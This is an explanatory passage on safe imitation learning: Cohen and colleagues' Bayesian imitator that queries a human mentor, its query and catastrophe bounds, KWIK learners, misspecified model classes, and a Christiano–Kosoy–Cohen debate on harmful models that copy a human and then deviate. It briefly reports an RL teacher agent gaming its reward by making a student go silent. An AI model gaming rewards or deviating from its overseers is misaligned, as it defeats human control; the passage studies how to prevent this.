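The true model can be dropped only if replies are random. If every model gives definite answers, each query can only eliminate wrong models, so the true model's weight never falls. In the example of the thousand requests with $\alpha = 0.000001$, Theorem 2 bounds the chance of dropping a rare manager's rule at 10%, but with definite answers the actual chance is zero.

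If the imitator drops the true model during a run, the remaining theorems guarantee nothing about that run. The designer can choose an acceptable probability $\delta$ of such a run and set $\alpha = \delta w$, but this requires knowing $w$.

### How closely it follows the manager

Suppose the imitator always keeps the true model. Then it gives each reply at most the probability the manager would, and the shortfalls add up to the probability of a query. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the guarded manager declines with probability 0.9, and the imitator declines on its own with probability 0.5. Both accept with probability 0.1, so the total shortfall is 0.4, which is the query probability. Theorem 3 therefore follows from Theorem 1 after dividing by the probability that the true model is always kept. The imitator's own choices converge to the manager's as queries become rarer.

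Even if the error at each step is small, events may unfold differently than they would have under the manager, because one early mistake can change all the later mail. Theorem 4 compares entire histories. Its fairness condition rules out a manager who changes her habits because the program now answers some of the mail. If each automatic reply said in a footer that software wrote it, clients might well react differently, and Theorems 4 and 5 would no longer apply.

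Even when the true model is kept, the imitator can send some replies more often than the manager would. In the example, it accepts 10% of requests on its own. It also asks the manager 40% of the time, and she accepts 10% of those requests, which adds 4%. In total, 14% of requests are accepted, instead of the 10% she would accept if she handled them all. In general, the probability of any reply is at most $1+\theta_q$ times what it would be if the manager were acting, and the example reaches that limit. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator is more cautious and asks 80% of the time, but the share of requests accepted rises to 18%.

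The proof of Theorem 4 uses this factor to show that each step adds at most $\theta_q$ to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then sums the expected query probabilities, which gives the $t^{2/3}$. The average divergence per step falls to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. Cohen says in the discussion that no amount of data would make his bound on the divergence approach zero. Someone with a long enough record might therefore be able to tell whether the imitator or the manager had been in charge.

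These bounds can also be far from the true values. For the single step above, the divergence is about 0.008, while the proof allows for 0.4.

### Events the manager would almost never cause

For a safety argument, the most relevant result is Theorem 5, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness". Let $B$ be a bad event, such as losing the firm's largest client within $t$ steps, and let $p$ be its probability if the manager handled all the mail. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator, in a run where it always keeps the true model, is at most

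$$\frac{t^2S}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2S}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

The bound falls to zero as $p$ does, however bad the event is. Earlier theory on imitation assumed a maximum loss, so it couldn't account for the possibility that the manager has an extremely good reason for never doing something.

But the bound depends on $p$ only through its logarithm, so it falls very slowly. According to a slightly sharper form in the proof, the bound is below some target $x$ only if

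$$p < x\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{t^2S}{x}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, if the designer wants the guarded manager's imitator to have at most a 1% chance of causing the event within 1,000 messages, the manager's own chance $p$ would have to be below about $10^{-1{,}600{,}000}$. A much simpler argument gives a better bound. Since $1+\theta_q$ is never more than 2, the imitator can at most double the probability of a history at each step, or multiply it by $2^{1000}$ over the run. With this bound, $p$ has to be below about $10^{-303}$, which is still far too small to verify for any real person.

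The result is therefore useful mainly for things the manager would never do. If $p$ is exactly zero, the imitator can cause the event only in a run where it drops the true model, so the total risk is at most $\alpha/w$. This bound follows from Theorem 2, the minimum rule and fairness, and doesn't depend on $S$.

In the discussion, a participant asks Cohen whether the probability of a catastrophe could be kept within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Cohen thinks so but hasn't proved it. His closest bound has a constant factor of around 40 and also depends on the prior weight of the truth. He is 75% confident that this comes from the proof technique and not the algorithm.

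One source of slack in the proof is its treatment of steps where the imitator is certain to query. The manager chooses the reply on such a step, so the probabilities are exactly hers, but the factor $1+\theta_q$ still allows them to double. If the imitator begins with a hundred certain queries, it has behaved exactly like the manager, yet the proof has already allowed for a factor of $2^{100}$.

### The restaurant experiment

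In the travel agency simulation described earlier, each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A model gives each feature for each client a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each model sets twelve of these probabilities, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the past recommendations more than 100 times better than the set the client wants.

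Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, and the imitator made $486.75 \pm 52.63$ queries per run. None of the 60 clients (three in each of 20 runs) quit, but this result is still compatible with a true quitting rate of up to about 5%.

One run shows how cautious the minimum rule can be. After 1,000 steps, the most probable model gave one possible recommendation to the second client a probability of 0.22, while other kept models gave it 0.11. The imitator used 0.11, although even the most probable of these other models had a posterior weight of only about one in five million. That model was kept because its weight was still far above $10^{-14}$.

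If all the models start with equal weights, then $w$ is $1/531{,}441$. There are 17 possible actions, including doing nothing, so Theorem 1 gives

$$S = 17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx 2\times10^{50}.$$

The expected sum of cubed query probabilities can't exceed the expected number of queries, estimated from the experiment at about 487. The theorem's bound is therefore more than $10^{47}$ times too high. The corresponding bound on the number of queries is about $6\times10^{19}$, although the run had only 32,768 steps. A run would need $2\times10^{50}$ steps before the theorem ruled out querying at every step.

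Most of this comes from the very small $\alpha$. Theorem 2 limits the chance of ever dropping the true model to about five in a billion, which is far stricter than a travel agency needs. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, that chance would still be at most 0.5%, and $S$ would fall to about $2\times10^{32}$.

The experiment was also an easy case, because each answer gave evidence about four features at once and so counted against a large share of the wrong models. But this explains only part of the gap. The example of the thousand requests is designed to be hard, and the bound there is still around $10^{19}$ or more, while the imitator makes 1,000 queries. So Theorem 1 proves that queries become rarer for every manager in the class, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many hours of her time the program will need. An experiment can provide an estimate, but only for managers like the simulated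 one.

### Weaknesses that the authors acknowledge

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses: the assumption that the true demonstrator is in the model class, and the need for a good choice of $\alpha$. They recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, the true model's weight. But the designer doesn't know which model is true, so doesn't know $w$. They say they can't offer general guidance on estimating $w$, because the answer depends entirely on the prior.

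With a prior based on program length, for example, $w$ depends on the length of the shortest program that reproduces the manager's behaviour, and nobody knows how long that is. If that program were one megabyte (eight million bits), $w$ would be around $2^{-8{,}000{,}000}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller.

An $\alpha$ that is too large is also harder to notice than one that is too small. If $\alpha$ is too small, the manager gets unnecessary questions and will probably complain. If it is too large, the program may stop asking early, which looks the same as having learned quickly.

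They also call the bound's dependence on $w$ a weakness. If the designer wants to keep the chance of dropping the true model at $\delta$, then $\alpha = \delta w$ and

$$S = |\mathcal A|\,\delta^{-3}w^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)\approx\frac{24\,|\mathcal A|}{\delta^3w^4}.$$

If the manager's prior weight is ten times lower, $S$ is 10,000 times higher. The bound on the expected number of queries depends on the cube root of $S$, so it is about 22 times higher. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of ten makes the bound ten times higher. Cohen and colleagues say they found only a "fairly circuitous" route to a proof and don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha$ can be improved. Some classes are hard for every learner, so whether any method could avoid the dependence on $1/w$ is a separate question.

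Plaut and colleagues (2024) write that Bayesian methods of asking for help are difficult in general because they need a prior that contains the truth or something close to it, and a problem in which a computer can calculate or approximate the posterior. Cohen and colleagues note that their imitator is computable with a class of linear-time programs. It is still far from practical, since it may have to compare up to $1/\alpha$ models at every step.

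### Later results

In the post announcing the paper, its authors wrote that they thought the bounds "could be made much tighter" and asked for help. Later papers have used Theorem 2 and the minimum rule more than the bound on queries, though *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) still cites the finite sum of cubes as the result on how quickly the imitator stops asking.

That paper considers an agent that tries to earn reward while staying close to an imitator of humans, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that no human would show, because it hasn't seen enough to rule that behaviour out, and the agent can exploit this. In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. With a total divergence budget of 20, it learned to say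 nothing, so the student also said nothing, which earned the teacher a neutral score every time. After the first few replies, staying silent used little of the budget.

The minimum rule prevents this if the true demonstrator would never behave that way. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, its probabilities are no higher than the demonstrator's. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do remains impossible. The experiment used an ordinary language model as the imitator, so it demonstrates the problem but doesn't test the minimum rule.

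In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to predictions of harm. Their system looks for a plausible theory of the world under which a proposed action is likely to cause harm, and rejects the action if that likelihood is too high. For data that aren't independent draws from one distribution, they use the same supermartingale to show that the true theory probably stays plausible. Their bounds also require the true theory to have a non-zero prior weight.

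A bound on queries can be much smaller if the learner chooses its own questions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) proves a bound for such a learner that grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, but an imitator has to deal with whatever messages arrive.

No one has yet built the imitator at a realistic scale. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes how to approximate the method with a feasible amount of computation as an open question. One suggestion is to train several neural networks and ask for help when they disagree. A commenter on the 2021 result objects that networks trained in the same way may make the same errors, so they would agree on a wrong reply and the imitator would not ask the manager. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also expresses reluctance to endorse such ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong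 argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities.

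## How many more queries does an improbable human cost?

The bound on the Bayesian imitator's queries grows as the manager's prior weight $w$ falls, and Cohen and colleagues don't know how much of this growth is avoidable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a partial answer in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In his example, any learner that never errs needs about $1/w$ queries.

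### One dissenter at a time

Christiano considers $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a deterministic human and $N$ decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. His example is like the thousand-request example, but without the rule that makes every request safe. Each of the remaining 1,000 rules makes exactly one request unsafe and now has a weight of 0.001.

Suppose the manager follows the rule that makes only request 700 unsafe. The other 999 rules all allow that request, and granting it is the catastrophe. For any other request, 998 of those rules allow it, as hers does, and one forbids it.

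The learner can't tell these situations apart, because in each one a single rule gives a different answer from all the others, and the learner doesn't know whether that rule is the true one. So it must ask about every request until the manager objects, which takes 700 queries. The average over the 1,000 possible managers is about 500. Cohen points out in his reply that the decisions aren't perfectly alike, because earlier answers rule out some hypotheses before later decisions arrive, but he accepts the conclusion. If the learner is allowed a 1% chance of error with each manager, it can skip only about 1% of the questions.

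With a million rules and a million requests, the average is about 500,000 queries. Christiano suspects that the prior weight $w$ of a real human's policy is below $2^{-10^{14}}$. In that case $1/w$ would have about 30 trillion digits.

For a deterministic manager, $1/w$ queries are also enough if the designer knows $w$. The weights add up to 1, so at most $1/w$ models have a weight of $w$ or more. The learner can discard all lighter models and run the enumeration algorithm on the rest, which takes at most $1/w-1$ queries.

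The number of queries is this high only if many models have about as much weight as the true one. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, only 19 models have a weight of at least one in a million, so imitating a manager with the lightest of these policies takes at most 18 queries. A prior based on program length is much less favourable. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but roughly doubles the number of possible programs, so the number of models with at least as much weight as the true one can grow almost as fast as $1/w$.

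### Why the prediction error stays small

A Bayesian learner that sees every answer has a total expected error of at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior probability it gives the true rule. For 1,000 equally likely rules, that is 6.9. This is consistent with Christiano's example because the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs.

With the manager who objects to request 700, the learner starts with a probability of 1/1,000 that she will refuse the first request. Each request she grants eliminates one rule and slightly raises the probability that she will refuse the next. By request 700, 301 rules remain, so the learner's probability of a refusal is 1/301.

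The error on each request is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to her actual answer. The first 699 requests together add $\ln(1000/301) = 1.2$, and request 700 adds $\ln 301 = 5.7$. The total is 6.9, as it would be for any of the other 999 managers.

Most of this error comes from the one request where a wrong reply is catastrophic. A learner that acts on the more likely answer makes one mistake, but to avoid it, the learner has to ask about every request where that mistake might occur. It learns very little from almost all of these questions. Identifying one rule among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and the first answer provides 0.011 bits on average.

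A learner that follows only the single most probable model does worse even as a predictor. Suppose it breaks ties between equally likely rules in numerical order. It refuses request 1 because rule 1 comes first, learns that this was wrong, and moves on to rule 2, which makes it refuse request 2. It makes 699 such mistakes before it reaches the true rule. According to Cohen and colleagues, error bounds for such learners tend to grow as $1/w$, and their imitator resembles this kind of learner more than one that averages over all its models. Under the imitator's minimum rule, a single model that disagrees with the rest is enough to cause a query if its posterior weight is above the threshold, whereas in an average 300 correct models can outweigh it.

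### Averaging over the prior doesn't help

Improbable managers are rare, but each adds as much to the average of $1/w$ as a probable one does, as with the imitator's query bound. That average therefore equals the number of models, whereas the average of $\ln(1/w)$ is only the entropy of the prior. The table compares the two averages for several priors.

| Prior | Average of $\ln(1/w)$ | Average of $1/w$ |
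|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely rules | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| A million equally likely rules | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| One rule with weight 0.99 and 1,000 with weight 0.00001 | 0.125 | 1,001 |
| Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | 1.39 | Infinite |

An average of bounds can exceed the average number of queries, but the two are almost equal in the third row. That row is the original example of the thousand requests. If the manager considers everything safe, the cautious learner asks 1,000 times. Averaged over the prior, it asks about 995 times when the requests arrive in numerical order.

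In that example, the probable manager has to answer more questions than most of the improbable ones. Her own $1/w$ is only 1.01, but the learner asks her 1,000 times because it has to rule out the others. To protect a human with a weight of one in 100,000, the learner has to keep models with weights that small under consideration, whoever the real human is. Every manager therefore has to answer extra queries because of the designer's caution.

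### A Bayesian learner that meets the KWIK standard

If the manager's replies are partly random, the learner needs to estimate its own error. It can't calculate this error directly because the error depends on the true model, so Lattimore and colleagues compute an upper bound on it from the models that are still plausible.

They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two sets of probabilities:

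$$h_t(\nu,\xi) = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{\nu(a)}-\sqrt{\xi(a)}\right)^2.$$

Here $\nu(a)$ is the probability of reply $a$ under a model, and $\xi(a)$ is the posterior-weighted average of that probability over all models. If this distance is at most 0.01, the two probabilities of any reply differ by at most 0.1.

With $K$ equally likely models, the learner does the following at each step:

1. It treats a model as plausible if the model's posterior weight has never fallen below $\delta/K$.
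2. It computes $\hat h_t$, the largest distance between $\xi$ and any plausible model.
3. If $\hat h_t \le \varepsilon$, it predicts with $\xi$. Otherwise it abstains.

As long as the true model stays plausible, the actual error can't exceed $\hat h_t$. The supermartingale argument used for the imitator shows that the true model stays plausible throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner therefore meets the KWIK accuracy requirement.

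To bound the number of abstentions, Lattimore and colleagues show that a wrong model can differ from the truth by only a limited amount before the answers make it implausible. In expectation, its squared distances from the truth add up to at most $\ln(K/\delta)$ before that happens. Adding this up over $K$ models gives a factor of $K$. With equal weights, their general result implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

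$$\sum_t \hat h_t \le 10K\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

Each abstention adds more than $\varepsilon$ to this sum, so there can be at most $(10K/\varepsilon)\ln(K/\delta)$ abstentions. For 1,000 models with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 9.9 million.

The learner in the paper sees every outcome, but for a finite class the same bound applies to an imitator that updates only on the answers to its queries. One can treat everything the imitator observes, including messages, its own replies and the manager's answers, as the sequence to predict. All the models assign the same probabilities to the parts that don't come from the manager, so only her answers change their relative weights. Steps without a query add nothing to the sum, and the argument for the other steps is unchanged.

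Lattimore and colleagues call the dependence on $K$ unfortunate, but say that the worst case occurs only when a single model differs from $\xi$ at each step. Their example is a class of $K$ sequences, each with a different number of ones followed by zeros. In the mail example, each possible manager would grant requests up to a different limit and then refuse the rest. Suppose the limits range from 0 to 999 and the real manager's limit is 999. Before each of the first 999 requests, exactly one surviving model predicts a refusal, so the learner abstains 999 times. The pattern is almost the same as in Christiano's example.

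When every answer tests every model, the number of models matters far less. Lattimore and colleagues tried their error estimate on 20,000 simulated sequences of 100 fair coin tosses. The class contained 41 possible biases, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The estimate stayed close to the standard error bound for a coin's bias, and it barely changed when the class had only 21 biases. They concluded that a much better bound should be possible in simple settings like this one.

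For an infinite class, the learner needs a value for the true model's prior weight, because the general formula for $\hat h_t$ includes it. Lattimore and colleagues suggest assuming a conservatively small $w$, which makes the number of queries of order $\frac1w\ln\frac1w$. They also suggest lowering the assumed weight slowly during the run, for example as $1/\sqrt t$, but leave the analysis to future work.

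### Counting only the harmful models

Kosoy replied to Christiano's example with a sketch of an algorithm that can need far fewer than $1/w$ queries. It relaxes the goal by allowing errors that do no harm. The details appear in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the sketch rests on these assumptions:

- There are two possible replies, and every hypothesis about the human is deterministic.
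- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$. The designer knows $\delta$, and the learner discards all lighter hypotheses at the start.
- The harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, which the designer also knows.
- A predictor that uses only harmless hypotheses is safe.
- Asking the human never turns safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour.

In this sketch, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are prior weights. They don't stand for a failure probability and an accuracy, as they do in KWIK.

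For each request, let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict "grant", and $p_1$ the total for those that predict "refuse". If all the survivors agree, or if $p_0$ and $p_1$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner chooses the answer with more weight. Otherwise it asks the human. Removing the harmful hypotheses can't reverse a lead of more than $\varepsilon$, so a predictor without them would have made the same choice.

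Suppose $\varepsilon = 2^{-10}$ (about one in a thousand) and $\delta = 2^{-20}$ (about one in a million). The queries then fall into two phases.

At first, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes nearly half of the remaining weight. After ten answers, the remaining weight is below $2\varepsilon$, which is about 0.002.

From then on, an answer may eliminate as few as one hypothesis. Each remaining hypothesis has a weight of at least $2^{-20}$, so fewer than 2,048 can be left. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so there can be at most 2,046 more queries.

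The learner makes at most 2,056 queries in total, while the enumeration algorithm could require up to 1,048,575. Kosoy gives the bound as roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$, which omits constants and equals 1,034 here.

The sketch doesn't contradict Christiano's lower bound. All the wrong hypotheses in his example are harmful, so with 1,000 hypotheses in total, $\varepsilon$ is 0.999, $\delta$ is 0.001 and the ratio is 999. Kosoy's algorithm then needs about as many queries as enumeration does.

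When $\varepsilon$ is small, the learner needs fewer queries because it is allowed to make harmless errors. Suppose the manager files newsletters in a special folder, but harmless hypotheses with much more weight predict that she deletes them. The learner will delete every newsletter without asking and will never find out that it is wrong. The sketch limits the number of queries but not the number of such mistakes.

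Kosoy describes the fourth assumption as plausible but wants a formal justification for it. In another comment, Kosoy points out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, one model might predict that a manager will offer a client a discount for early payment, and another might predict that the manager will apply the discount but waive the deadline. Either policy could be sensible by itself, but a program that switches between them might give the discount and still not get paid.

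Christiano questions the last assumption. If many cautious systems stop to ask at the same time, the delay itself could do damage. He accepts that the sketch settles the number of queries for deterministic humans and Bayesian predictors. For humans whose choices are partly random, he guesses the number would be of order $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, or about a million with the values above, because a harmful hypothesis could differ from the truth by only a small shift in probabilities.

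Kosoy expects the extension to random replies to be mostly technical. Cohen is less sure, because probabilities that tend to zero can have an infinite sum unless each is exactly 0 or 1.

### How large is the ratio?

Kosoy's bound is useful only if $\varepsilon/\delta$ isn't enormous, and much of the discussion in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is about how large this ratio is. Christiano assigns "significant probability" to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. If the manager answered one query per second, $2^{100}$ queries would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years.

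His argument assumes a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't find it surprising if an accurate model of the human needed 100 more bits than an effective harmful one. Those 100 bits are a ten-billionth of the description, but they give the harmful model $2^{100}$ times the prior weight of the accurate one.

Cohen replies that most wrong models would fail early. If the first thing a learner observes is a whole paragraph of text, he expects at least half of the models with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. While this continues, each observation at least halves the weight of the competing models, so the number of queries grows only as the logarithm of $1/w$. In their paper, Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest starting with consecutive queries and treating the resulting posterior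 as the new prior. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one answer nearly doubles the weight of the truth. At that rate, a weight of one in a million would rise to about one half after 19 answers.

If this phase ends, the remaining wrong models can all predict the manager well. Cohen argues that the number of queries from then on depends on the weight of the harmful models relative to the correct one, so the extremely low prior weight of any detailed model of a person no longer matters.

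Christiano agrees that the growth would be logarithmic for a while, but objects that the existing theorem would then contribute little to the safety argument, which would depend on the claim that wrong models fail early. He wants a formal analysis of that step. Cohen agrees, but suspects that formalizing it might just mean he would write his informal argument in mathematical notation and "name it Assumption 2".

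Cohen also doubts that harmful models are simpler than the accurate one. A harmful model has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate from it. The first part is already a model of the human, so he expects it to be shorter than the full harmful model. His best estimate of the number of extra bits the accurate model needs is therefore negative. This is his main view, but he says he works on the problem in case it is wrong.

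Christiano answers that part of a computation can have a longer description than the whole. For example, a short program could generate and run a direct simulation of the human that takes more bits to write down than the short program does. He adds that if Cohen's argument worked, the designer could just use the simplest model and might not need an imitator that asks for help.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post from May 2021, rejects the general form of Cohen's argument. It discusses the claim that a model with goals of its own must be more complex than one without, because it needs a world model plus something else. According to the post, nobody knows how to prove such a lower bound on complexity.

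The ratio of weights can also overstate the number of queries. Cohen notes that a single harmful model with $n$ times the weight of the accurate model takes one query to stop, not $n$. Christiano replies that if one harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the accurate one, there should be around $2^{100}$ harmful models simpler than the accurate one, because one can add extra bits to the shortest. He allows that these bits might be useless or useful. If they don't change a model's behaviour, one answer eliminates all the copies. The number of queries approaches $2^{100}$ only if the bits produce models that go wrong on different messages.

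A better prior might also reduce the ratio. Kosoy expects most flaws in a prior to affect $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ similarly, which would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. Christiano is "kind of scared" of relying on this, because he thinks almost any remaining flaw could favour the harmful models.

Each extra bit doubles the ratio, so a small error in estimating the models' lengths greatly changes the number of queries. A difference of 10 bits allows about a thousand queries in Kosoy's second phase. A difference of 20 bits allows about a million, even though 20 bits is only two parts in a hundred billion of the length of a trillion-bit model.

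## What happens when the true human is outside the model class?

If no model in the class matches the human, the true model's prior weight $w$ is zero. The bounds of Cohen and colleagues contain $1/w$, so they become infinite and guarantee nothing. KWIK's limit on abstentions doesn't depend on $w$ and still holds, but its accuracy guarantee applies only to functions in the class.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and colleagues argue that realizability is easier to achieve for an imitator than for an agent that has to model the whole world, because the world contains the agent. An imitator only has to model one person, and it "can just be bigger" than she is. A bigger computer allows a bigger model class, but the designer still has to include the person's policy in it. In the discussion, Christiano says he expects that a satisfactory result will have to drop the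 realizability assumption.

### A Bayesian imitator that settles on a wrong model

Suppose the manager receives many requests of the same kind, and the model class contains two equally weighted models of her. In one, she says yes with probability 1/3, and in the other with probability 2/3. She actually says yes at random, half the time. The designer sets $\alpha$ to one in a million.

While the imitator keeps both models, the lowest probability they give to either reply is 1/3, so it says yes a third of the time, says no a third of the time, and asks the manager the rest of the time. Each yes from her doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 model, and each no halves them. Since she is equally likely to give either answer, the net number of doublings is a fair random walk that moves up or down by one with each query.

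The imitator drops a model when its weight falls below one in a million. This takes a lead of 20 doublings, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. A fair random walk takes $20^2 = 400$ steps on average to get 20 away from its starting point, so the imitator makes about 400 queries over about 1,200 messages. Then only one model is left, so there is no disagreement and the imitator never asks again. From then on, it says yes either a third or two thirds of the time, and each reply's probability stays wrong by 1/6.

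A smaller $\alpha$ only delays this. With $\alpha$ at one in a trillion, the imitator makes about 1,600 queries and ends up with the same error.

The number of queries depends on how the manager differs from the models:

| Manager's probability of saying yes | Average queries before the imitator drops a model | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 on every request (in the class) | 60 | None, except in about one run in a million |
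| 1/2 on every request | 400 | 1/6 on every request |
| 2/3 on invoices, 1/3 on invitations, in the least helpful order | 4.2 million | 1/3 on one of the two kinds |

In the last row, an invitation arrives whenever the 2/3 model is ahead and an invoice whenever it is behind, so each answer tends to reduce the leading model's advantage. The manager would notice this failure, because the program would ask her for help with a third of her mail for years. In the middle row, the program asks for a while and then stops, just as it would if it had learned her habits.

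### The closest model in the class

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that when every model in the class is wrong, the posterior concentrates near the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Their theorem requires the prior to put enough weight near that model and limits how complex the class can be. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior isn't enough.

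Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) shows that the posterior need not converge when several models are equally close to the truth, as in the example above. A learner that saw all the manager's answers would keep switching which model it favored. After 10,000 answers, one model would typically be ahead by about 80 doublings, but the other would eventually overtake it. The imitator instead commits to whichever model first leads by 20 doublings, because it then stops collecting the answers that could reverse the lead.

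The imitator can therefore do worse than these theorems suggest. Suppose the manager says yes 55% of the time, so the 2/3 model is closer than the 1/3 model. A learner that saw every answer would settle on the 2/3 model. But in about 1.8% of runs, the imitator drops that model after an unlucky series of answers and keeps the 1/3 model forever.

The theorems don't apply directly to an imitator. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, and Ramamoorthi and colleagues give only a preliminary extension to independent draws from different distributions. An imitator's observations aren't independent, because the manager's mail depends on earlier replies and the imitator's uncertainty determines which of her answers it sees.

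Even the closest model can be dangerous. Suppose the manager accepts half of all requests, declines the other half, and never forwards the client list to a stranger. The class contains two equally weighted models:

- Model A accepts and declines equally often, but forwards the list once in 1,000 messages.
- Model B never forwards the list, but declines 55% of the time and accepts 45%.

Model A diverges from the manager by 0.001 per answer, and model B by 0.005. Giving a small probability to something that never happens adds very little to a model's divergence, so the evidence favours A. As long as the imitator keeps both models, the minimum rule prevents it from forwarding the client list. But after about 3,400 answers, spread over about 68,000 messages, the odds in favour of A reach a million to one and the imitator drops B. From then on, it forwards the list about once in every 1,000 messages.

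### A cautious learner that becomes certain too early

The KWIK learner fails differently. In the example of the thousand requests, the manager who objects to requests 200 and 700 is just outside the class. When the requests arrive in numerical order, her objection to request 200 leaves the learner with a single rule. Under that rule request 700 is safe, so the learner grants it without asking.

Unlike the Bayesian imitator in the first example, which was slightly wrong on every message, this learner is right about 999 requests and wrong only about request 700. It assigns probability 1 to the manager approving that request, so its error there is 1, the largest possible.

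The answers to the learner's own questions led to this mistake. The learner would have asked about request 700 if it had arrived first, but by the time it arrived, the learner had drawn a false conclusion from the manager's 200 correct answers. Stricter values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ wouldn't help, since there is no noise and the learner already behaves as if both were zero.

### When a learner can notice that its class is wrong

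A learner can tell that the manager is outside the class if her answers contradict every rule in it. But if there are only two possible replies, a cautious learner that sees only the answers to its own queries can never find this out. It asks only when the rules that fit her past answers disagree. At least one of those rules then predicts "safe" and at least one predicts "unsafe", so at least one will still fit whichever answer she gives.

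In other settings, an answer can eliminate every rule. If the manager has a third possible reply, such as forwarding the request to a colleague, she may give it when none of the surviving rules predicted it. She may also report a mistake without being asked. If she complains that the program granted request 700, her complaint contradicts the last surviving rule and shows that the class is wrong, but only after the mistake.

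When models are random, an answer rules one out only if the model gave that answer zero probability. The evidence against the whole class can still be strong. In the example where the manager says yes half the time, suppose the imitator drops the 1/3 model after exactly 400 queries. Yeses then lead by 20, so it has seen 210 yeses and 190 noes. The surviving model predicts about 267 yeses, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 210 is six standard deviations too low. The posterior doesn't reflect this because it only compares the models with each other. Although both models fit these answers badly, the surviving one fits them a million times better than the dropped one.

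A designer could therefore test how well the surviving model fits before allowing the imitator to stop asking. She could also have the program ask about a random sample of messages it would otherwise handle alone. The value of such spot checks depends on how often the program is wrong. With a check on 1% of messages:

- For the manager who says yes half the time, 10,000 messages provide about 100 answers. About 50 of them are yeses, where the surviving model predicts 67, which is a clear discrepancy.
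- For the manager who objects to every even-numbered request, the cautious learner stops asking after two queries and then makes 499 errors. The chance that the checks catch at least one of them is about 99.3%.
- For the manager who objects to requests 200 and 700, only one error remains after the learner stops asking. The chance of catching it is 1%.

The program would have to ask the human for help on 95% of the remaining requests to have a 95% chance of catching the error on request 700. Spot checks are therefore good at finding repeated errors but offer little protection against a rare disaster.

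### Accepting answers that are only roughly right

One way to repair KWIK is to require only that the class approximate the truth. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) do this in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, where "agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume the truth is in the class.

A finite class with exact answers shows how this can work. Suppose the learner predicts the probability that the manager will decline a message, and when it asks, she tells it the exact probability. Suppose also that some rule in the class is within $D$ of her probability on every message, and that the designer knows $D$. The learner then does the following:

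1. It keeps every rule that is within $D$ of all the answers so far.
2. If the predictions of the remaining rules for a new message span a range of at most $2D$, it predicts the midpoint.
3. Otherwise it asks.

When the learner asks, the highest and lowest predictions are more than $2D$ apart. They can't both be within $D$ of the answer, so each query eliminates at least one rule, and the learner asks at most $|H|-1$ times. When the learner predicts the midpoint, the good rule is within $D$ of it and the manager is within $D$ of the good rule, so the error is at most $2D$.

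This requires no more queries than the original enumeration algorithm, but the guarantee is weaker. In the example with the 1/3 and 2/3 models, $D$ is 1/6. The two predictions are exactly $2D$ apart, so the learner predicts 1/2 without asking. That happens to be correct, but the prediction is only guaranteed to be within 1/3 of the truth.

For definite yes-or-no answers, the method gives no protection. The manager who objects to requests 200 and 700 differs from the closest rule on only one request in a thousand, but on that request the difference is 1. So $D$ is 1, and the error bound of 2 is meaningless.

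Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object to approximation guarantees for a similar reason. Such guarantees typically require a model to be accurate everywhere, but realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. For example, a model of the manager might be excellent for routine mail but useless in a crisis.

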